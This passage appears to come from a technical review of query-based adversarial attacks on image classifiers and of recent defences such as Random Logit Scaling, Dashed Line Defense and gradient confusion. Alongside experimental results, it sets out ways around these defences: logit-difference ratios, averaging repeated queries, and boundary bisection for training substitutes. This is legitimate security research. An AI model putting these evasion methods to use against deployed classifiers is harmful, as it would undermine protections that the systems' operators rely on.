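QueryNet is much less vulnerable to the same noise because it trains on whole scores. If its substitute's score for a class is off by 0.10, noise of 0.01 is a tenth of the error that training has to correct.

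In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) tested how well averaging repeated answers works against defences that add noise. They ran Square Attack for up to 1,000 steps on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. With noise added to the pixels before classification, the attack succeeded on 56.8% of pictures when it queried each candidate once and 82.7% when it averaged ten answers per candidate. With noise added to the logits, averaging raised the success rate from 56.5% to 69.9%. On a test set of 1,000 pictures, the two defences lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.78 and 0.44 percentage points respectively.

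Averaging too many answers lowered the success rate. In a separate test against the same pixel noise, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time with 25 answers per candidate but only 83.7% with 100, probably because a budget of 10,000 queries then allows only 100 steps.

Averaging repeated queries doesn't help if the noise is fixed for each input, because the target returns the same wrong score every time. The attacker would have to average over slightly different images instead, which works only if the noise varies between them much more than the true score does.

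### LeBA against defended classifiers

The closest published evidence on disturbed feedback comes from Yang and colleagues, who attacked Inception-V3 under three separate defences. The first was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from each picture before classification. The second was a guided denoiser, a network that tries to remove adversarial changes, and the third was adversarial training.

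| Target | TIMI alone | Success rate, SimBA++ → LeBA | Mean queries, successes only | Saved by training | Saved, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.0% | 99.2% → 99.4% | 295.7 → 243.8 | 18% | 19% |
| JPEG compression | 48.2% | 98.2% → 98.8% | 325.1 → 273.0 | 16% | 22% |
| Guided denoiser | 39.3% | 98.5% → 98.8% | 407.9 → 343.6 | 16% | 17% |
| Adversarial training | 39.2% | 98.7% → 98.9% | 422.9 → 355.0 | 16% | 16% |

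The defences made the attacks longer but hardly changed the share of queries that training saved. When failed attacks are counted, every LeBA run on a defended target used fewer queries than every SimBA++ run on the same target, so the saving is unlikely to be due to chance.

Attacks that estimate the gradient from small random changes did much worse. JPEG compression cut NES's success rate from 88.2% to 14.9%, and the denoiser cut the rate for RGF, the search behind P-RGF, from 97.7% to 22.0%. The defences probably removed much of the fine noise these methods rely on, while LeBA's larger patches survived.

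Each of the three defences creates a somewhat different classifier and returns that classifier's unaltered scores, so a substitute can still learn from them. A defence that alters the scores after classification is a harder test.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues propose Random Logit Scaling, a defence that multiplies all the logits by a random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. For example, if a picture has logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for fox, cat still scores highest whatever the value of m.

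| m | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 (no defence) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The attacker sees the probability for "cat" move between 0.69 and 1.00 although the picture hasn't changed. The log probability moves by 0.37, about 170 times the signal in the noise example, so LeBA would be training almost entirely on this variation.

Users who rely on the confidence scores are worse off. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a classifier's reported confidence and how often it is right. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it rose from 2.7% to an average of 4.0% with m between 0.5 and 10, and to 4.5% with m up to 100 or 1,000. That last figure is close to the classifier's error rate of 4.47%, which would also be its calibration error if it always reported 100% confidence. With the wider ranges, the probabilities therefore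 contain little more than the label.

Averaging also helped the attacker here, but less. Square Attack's success rate against the narrower range rose from 40.5% with one query per candidate to 55.5% with ten. In a separate test with 100 queries per candidate, it reached 74.1%.

An attacker may be able to get round the defence with much less effort by using ratios of logit differences. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and receives the scaled logits. Multiplying every logit by m also multiplies every difference between logits by m, so m cancels when the attacker divides one difference by another. In the example, (cat − dog) ÷ (cat − fox) is 0.4 for every m. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the "dog" logit equals the "cat" logit, so a search could lower it directly. A substitute could also train on logits rescaled to a standard length. The paper's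 adaptive attack only averages repeated answers. If the target returned rounded probabilities instead of logits, large values of m would make the ratio impossible to calculate.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, avoid randomness. Their defence raises or lowers the top score so that the margin over the runner-up follows a broken line with many jumps. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ, and each interval into narrow strips. If b is the start of the interval containing the true margin L, the returned margin is

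- b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b) in half of the strips, where it falls as the true margin falls
- b + hτ − h(L − b) in the other half, where it rises as the true margin falls

The main experiments used τ = 6, which implies that the scores are logits, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. With h = 0.3 and strips 0.12 wide, an attacker making steady progress would see the following.

| True margin | 2.05 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
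|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned margin | 1.19 | 3.20 | 3.17 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

A search that accepts only lower margins would stop at the first picture. Looking for higher margins instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the direction changes from strip to strip.

An earlier defence called AAA bends the attacker's loss into a smooth wave. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both broke it by reversing direction whenever the search stalled. In Dashtbani et al.'s test, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

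On an ImageNet WideResNet-50, ordinary Square Attack reduced accuracy to 1.6% without the defence and 72.3% with it. The strongest tactic that Fu and colleagues tried, which sometimes accepts a worse image to avoid getting stuck, lowered the defended network's accuracy to 60.9%. The defence never changes a label, but it can move the margin by up to 6, and the paper doesn't report calibration error.

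The researchers also analyse a version that picks between the two lines at random. They reject it because an attacker could repeat a query until both answers appeared, which they calculate takes five queries on average when the two are equally likely. The correct number is three, the average number of coin tosses needed to see both heads and tails, so the random version is even weaker than they say.

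A substitute may work better than a search against the fixed version, because training can combine many steps, whereas a search has to accept or reject each one. Within the strips, the returned margin changes by +0.7 or −0.3 times the true change. These factors average +0.2, so the combined steps still point in the correct direction, but the signal is weaker. The jumps between strips would dominate LeBA's squared error unless the attacker discarded implausibly large changes. QueryNet could do better than LeBA, because the defence alters only the top score and leaves the others accurate. These are predictions from the formula, and the paper tests only versions of Square Attack.

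### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that computes, for each query, how the classifier's logits respond to the pixels. It then adjusts the returned probabilities, without changing the top label, so that the gradient an attacker would estimate from them points away from the true one. The same image always gets the same probabilities, so averaging repeated queries doesn't help the attacker.

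On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an L-infinity limit and at most 1,000 queries per image, gradient confusion reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, while Random Logit Scaling reduced it to 47.3%. On a vision transformer, gradient confusion was a weaker defence than Random Logit Scaling and AAA against some attacks.

This defence adds about 15% to classification time and distorts the scores more than the other defences in the comparison. The absolute changes to the class probabilities added up to 0.58 per picture on average, against 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. A change of 0.58 could mean a confidence of 0.90 falling to 0.61, with the other classes gaining 0.29 in total. The method is supposed to limit the total change to 0.50, but it rescales the probabilities afterwards, which may explain the excess. The paper doesn't report calibration error.

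A substitute trained on these answers would learn a gradient that is wrong in a consistent way. How much this matters depends on the angle between the exposed gradient and the true one. Javeri and colleagues measured this angle on ten ImageNet pictures, and many of the values were near 50° (a cosine of 0.64). On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average stayed around 25° to 28° during an attack (a cosine of about 0.89). A frozen gradient with a cosine of just 0.05 can replace hundreds of queries on ImageNet, so a substitute might still be an excellent guide if it could learn the exposed gradient accurately.

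The angle probably explains only part of the defence's effect. For very small random steps, the chance of misjudging the direction of a change is the angle divided by 180°, or about 15% at 27°. That should slow a search but not stop most of its attacks. Sudden jumps in the returned scores may explain much of the effect, and they would make the gradient harder to learn.

### The missing test

| Defence | Same answer to a repeated query | Accuracy lost | Other reported costs | Tested against a retrained substitute |
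|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit Scaling | No | None | Calibration error up from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5% | No |
| Dashed Line Defense | Yes | None | Margin moves by up to 6 | No |
| Gradient confusion | Yes | None | Average change of 0.58 in the probabilities, 15% more time | No |

None of the three papers tests an attack that uses a substitute, whether retrained or frozen, so it is an open question how well these defences would work against retraining. The two attacks on AAA are a reason not to assume that a defence will hold against methods its designers didn't try.

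The published results suggest that a frozen substitute would remain largely useful. All three defences leave the labels unchanged, so an example that transfers directly still fools the target. The successful Square Attacks against gradient confusion averaged 11 queries on CIFAR-10, which suggests that most succeeded before misleading scores could affect them much. An attack that starts with TIMI would probably have many more early successes, though retraining the substitute on false scores could reduce them. A cautious attacker would keep an untouched copy of the substitute and compare how often candidates from each version transfer.

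### Rounded scores and labels alone

Rounding is a simpler way to limit feedback. If the target returns two decimal places, a change of 0.002 usually disappears. About one time in five, it crosses a rounding boundary and appears as 0.01, five times its real size. The average over many pictures is still right, so LeBA could still learn, but slowly. Repeating a query doesn't help, because the same picture always gets the same rounded score. Four decimal places would hide very little. QueryNet could work with two, since rounding changes each score by at most 0.005.

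If the classifier returns only labels, LeBA and QueryNet have no scores to train on. The hybrid attack's training step could stay the same because it already ignores the scores, but the attacker would have to replace AutoZOOM or NES with a search that needs only labels. Dashtbani and colleagues say such searches take thousands of queries per example, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks. Both they and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defences don't stop label-only attacks.

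An attacker can still get more from labels than the hybrid attack does. Given two pictures that the target labels "cat" and "dog", the attacker can query the picture halfway between them, keep the half where the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries locate a class boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. If the boundary lies between "cat" and "dog", the target's scores for those two classes are almost equal there, and the attacker can train the substitute to make its own scores equal at the same point. A defence that preserves every label can't falsify this measurement. However, each measurement takes ten queries, and none of the three attacks compared at the start of this section uses this method.
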